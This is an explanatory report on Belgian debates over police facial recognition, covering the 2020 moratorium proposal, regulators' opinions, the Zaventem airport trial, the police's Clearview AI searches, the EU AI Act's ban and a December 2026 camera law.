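In June 2020, three members of the Chamber proposed a resolution asking the federal government for a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in security cameras in public and private places. They were Gilles Vanden Burre and Jessika Soors of the Green group and François De Smet of DéFI, a small French-speaking party. They also wanted the Chamber to debate the subject, so that the technology could be introduced only with strict guarantees for human rights.

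Vanden Burre, Soors and De Smet (2020) used the airport as their main Belgian example in *Proposition de résolution pour la mise en place d'un moratoire*. They recalled De Mesmaeker's announcement and quoted long passages of the supervisory body's ruling of 16 September 2019. Their best argument was that nobody yet knew how the technology would affect people's rights, and that a country should find out before installing it. The Danish Institute for Human Rights had given the Danish government the same advice. California had also chosen a pause, passing a law in October 2019 that barred facial recognition on police officers' cameras until 1 January 2023.

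Some of the evidence cited by supporters of a pause is now dated. They pointed to a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people charged with crimes. They also cited research showing that IBM's and Microsoft's systems recognised the gender of white men much better than that of women or people with darker skin. Police forces have since reported very few false matches, so anyone arguing for a pause today has to rely more on the lack of rules about whom the police may look for and who checks them.

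The pause would probably have changed little in law. In March 2020 Philippe De Backer, then the minister responsible for privacy, told Vanden Burre that neither the Police Act nor the general camera law allowed facial recognition cameras. If he was right, a pause would have forbidden something already illegal, and a resolution does not bind the government anyway. But it could have put political pressure on ministers not to legalise the cameras before parliament had debated them. De Backer favoured a pause and said Belgium had always pushed for a five-year one at European level. The European Commission considered the idea, then settled for a "broad European debate" in its white paper of February 2020.

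The proposal covered only software on security cameras, so the police could still have searched collections of existing photos, as federal investigators had been doing until February of that year.

The Greens joined the federal government in October 2020, but the Chamber's Interior Committee did not ask the Data Protection Authority for an opinion on the proposal until November 2021. It is unclear whether the committee ever voted on it. If the proposal was still pending when parliament dissolved for the June 2024 election, it would ordinarily have lapsed. A pause that began in June 2020 would have ended in mid-2023, before the EU adopted its own rules.

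### What the two regulators advised

The Data Protection Authority (Autorité de protection des données) normally advises on draft legislation, not resolutions, but it made an exception because of the subject's importance. In its *Avis n° 248/2021 du 17 décembre 2021* (2021), it did not oppose a moratorium while experts carried out thorough technical and legal studies. But it expected the pressure to use these systems to grow simply because they existed. It thought it was high time to examine the whole problem and, if necessary, regulate it. It left open whether Belgium or an international body should act first.

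The authority also said that the drafters of such a law should first establish which facts justify the measure, how well it works and whether something less intrusive would do. The law should then specify who is responsible for the data, what the data are for, which data the system needs, how long it keeps them, whose data it processes, and who may receive them and when. The authority took most of these requirements from the general data protection rules, although police work falls under separate ones. It also relied on the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which bind the police as well.

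A pause is useful only if somebody does this work in the meantime. In its opinion on the proposal (DA210029, 24 January 2022), the supervisory body backed a moratorium but also wanted a legal framework for pilots, because nobody can measure error rates or bias without testing.

The 2017 test supports both halves of that opinion. The police learned that the software performed badly, but without a published error rate, parliament learned almost nothing it could use in a debate. A law on trials could require the police to publish results for different groups of people and to end each trial on a fixed date. It could also require them to put volunteers on the watchlist and have them walk past the cameras at known times, so that the police could count how often the software missed someone.

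However, a pilot in a working terminal still scans people who never volunteered. A law that allows pilots would therefore authorise live facial recognition, even if only temporarily and in a few places. A pilot might also simply continue, as the British rail trial did. If parliament wants the pilots to inform its decision, it would be safer to require a new vote before the police use the technology beyond them.

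### The case for authorisation

Pieter De Crem, the interior minister in the same government, was more favourable to the technology than De Backer. In a written answer to Soors in 2020, he called facial recognition a potentially interesting resource for finding people, one of the police's main tasks, and thought that processing biometric data could make the security services more efficient. But he wanted a solid legal basis first, so that investigators could validly use the results in a criminal case. The police had set up a working group of lawyers and officers to study the law on biometric data in general. Vanden Burre and colleagues took the two ministers' disagreement as proof that the Chamber needed to debate the subject without delay.

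De Crem makes a good point about criminal cases. If an arrest begins with an unlawful alert, the suspect's lawyer can challenge the resulting evidence, so the police have their own reasons to want a clear law. Authorisation could also protect the public better than a vague prohibition does, because a law can limit the watchlist, require approval for each deployment and make the police report their results. The supervisory body could then enforce those conditions.

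The case for authorising police facial recognition is strongest for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism, and much weaker for replacing random checks, which De Mesmaeker proposed in 2019.

In January 2022 the commissioner general of the federal police asked the supervisory body, the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière, whether the Police Act already allowed facial recognition on photos in the police's own databases. Officers might use this to check whether a suspect in one case also appears in another, which would take far too much time and staff by hand. The supervisory body declined to rule on the question, but wrote that any such use would need clear and precise rules, which the Act did not contain. Parliament could authorise this more easily than live recognition because the police would not have to scan anyone in the street.

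### Clearview AI and the airport ruling

The Clearview AI case was the first real test of whether the airport ruling held. Clearview, an American company, had collected more than ten billion photos of faces from news sites, social media and other public web pages. When a police officer uploads a photo, the software searches the collection for the same face and returns links to the pages where the matching photos came from.

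On 14 October 2019, four weeks after the supervisory body adopted the airport ruling, Europol opened a two-week meeting in The Hague to identify victims of child sexual abuse. The participants received trial licences for Clearview. Belgian federal investigators tried the software there and kept using it after they returned home, until 10 February 2020. They used it on images from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects pictures of unidentified victims and offenders, and also tested it on photos of themselves and their colleagues.

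The investigators made 78 searches, none of which produced a result in an investigation, according to the record of a parliamentary hearing on the case (Chanson, 2022, *Enquête de contrôle de l’Organe de contrôle de l’information policière*). BuzzFeed News had reported between 100 and 500 searches. The figure of 78 comes from Clearview, and the supervisory body could not verify it because it has no authority over the company.

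The police did not volunteer any of this. When the supervisory body asked in March 2020 whether they were using or testing facial recognition, they replied in May that they knew of no such use "at the organisational level". But the directorate that fights serious and organised crime had known about Clearview in writing since at least 7 November 2019, and the federal judicial police had considered paying for it. The searches came to light only after BuzzFeed published its figure in August 2021. The supervisory body criticised the police more for failing to disclose the searches than for carrying them out. The commissioner general attributed this failure to a combination of circumstances and saw no deliberate concealment.

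In its 2022 report, the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière again found that the police had no specific legal basis and that a trial is not exempt from the law. The police did not defend the Clearview searches as lawful. The commissioner general promised that they would not use Clearview unless the law allowed it, and the interior minister told parliament the same. The airport ruling's reading of the law therefore held, but within a month the ruling had failed to restrain the police. The supervisory body learned of both the airport trial and the Clearview searches from journalists.

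At Zaventem, the software scanned everyone who passed a live camera to find the few people on a list. With Clearview, investigators took a photo from a case file and looked for that face in a huge stored collection, so they did not have to film anyone. The police also kept control of the biometric data at the airport, whereas the Clearview searches sent photos from police files to a private company outside the EU. The Police Act strictly limits who may receive police data, and such a company is not among the permitted recipients. The police had no say in how long Clearview kept the photos or what commercial use it made of them, even though some could show abused children.

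The Clearview searches had a more sympathetic purpose than the airport cameras and did not scan a crowd, but they exposed very sensitive pictures to a risk that the airport system did not create. A Belgian law would therefore need separate rules for live cameras and for searches of stored photos, and would have to settle whether the police may use an outside company for either.

### The EU rule on live facial recognition

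The EU's AI Act has settled part of the argument about live cameras. Since 2 February 2025, article 5 has banned the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, apart from three exceptions:

- They may search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
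- They may look for someone suspected or convicted of certain serious crimes, such as murder, terrorism or drug trafficking, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The police can rely on these exceptions only if their country has passed a law that allows some or all of them and sets detailed rules for their use. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the people they are specifically looking for, within limits on time and place. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an urgent case they may start before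 registering it.

Under the AI Act, live police facial recognition stays banned in any country that passes no law authorising it. This helps opponents of the technology. In 2020 they had to persuade the government to declare a moratorium, whereas now those who want live recognition have to get a bill through parliament. The Act also lets countries adopt stricter rules, so an explicit Belgian ban could cover facial recognition on recorded footage, which the Act treats as a high-risk use but does not forbid. A later parliament could repeal such a ban, but it would have to do so openly.

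The rule is harder to apply to airports. The AI Act counts a place as publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter it, even if it is privately owned or entry requires a ticket. But the Act's preamble excludes border control areas and gives airports as an example of places that can be partly public and partly not.

### A repeat of the Zaventem trial

If the police switched the 2017 system back on in the departure hall with matching enabled, the EU ban would apply, even though a company runs the airport and even if the software had improved. Calling the project a pilot would not exempt it, because the AI Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The dispute over whether a snapshot kept for a fraction of a second counts as a database would also matter much less, because the ban depends on whether the system identifies people from a distance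 in real time, which it can do without keeping their data.

The EU ban would probably not apply at passport control, so a camera above the passport queue would be an obvious way around it. However, the supervisory body's 2019 objection would still apply there, because the AI Act does not supply the missing legal basis in Belgian law.

The snapshots that inspectors found in August 2019 would probably fall outside the EU ban as well, because the matching had been disconnected and the software was no longer identifying anyone. Ordinary data protection law would still forbid them, as it did then.

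Even if parliament passed a law using every exception in the AI Act, the plan De Mesmaeker announced in 2019 would still be too broad. He admired how customs officers in São Paulo picked out people with a criminal record, but a record is not one of the permitted reasons for a search. The police would have to look for particular people wanted for one of the listed crimes. Ordinary theft is not on the list, so they could not use the cameras to catch pickpockets, a likely target at an airport. A search for an identified terrorist after an attack like that of March 2016 would have a much better chance of approval. The Act leaves much more room for cameras that the police switch on for a particular search than for ones that run all day in case somebody of interest walks past.

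### The camera law of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the Chamber adopted a bill from the interior minister, Bernard Quintin, that makes it easier for the police to watch surveillance camera footage live. They may do so when they need the images to intervene immediately, and may also rewind the footage, according to Aktualności.BE's *Policja z łatwiejszym dostępem do obrazu z kamer na żywo* (2026), which draws on the newspaper La Libre Belgique. Haberler's *Belçika'da polisin kamera yetkisini genişleten tasarı Parlamentoda kabul edildi* (2026) also describes access to live images and past recordings.

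Neither account mentions facial recognition, and the conditions they describe do not suit it. Under the new law, the police need a reason to intervene before they look at the images, whereas live facial recognition scans everyone until an alert gives officers a reason to intervene. A law that used the AI Act's exceptions would also have to specify which searches it allowed and who could authorise them, and neither account describes such rules. Unless the law contains provisions that neither account reports, it does not authorise facial recognition, and the legal gap that stopped the airport cameras in 2019 remains.

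The law could still make facial recognition easier to introduce later. In 2022 the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière pointed out that the police could apply the technology to images from their own cameras and from those of other organisations, such as public transport companies. The more of these other organisations' cameras the police can watch live, the more cameras a future law on facial recognition could cover without anyone installing new ones. Parliament would then be deciding on a much larger system than the four cameras at Zaventem.

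The governing parties voted for the bill. Aktualności.BE reported that the Socialists (PS), the Workers' Party (PTB) and the Greens, who had proposed the moratorium in 2020, voted against the bill, while Vlaams Belang and the liberals of Anders (formerly Open VLD) abstained. The law also gives police security agents, who until now worked mainly in courts, new tasks at the country's points of entry. They will be able to help with border checks and forced removals, which the aviation police handle at Brussels Airport.
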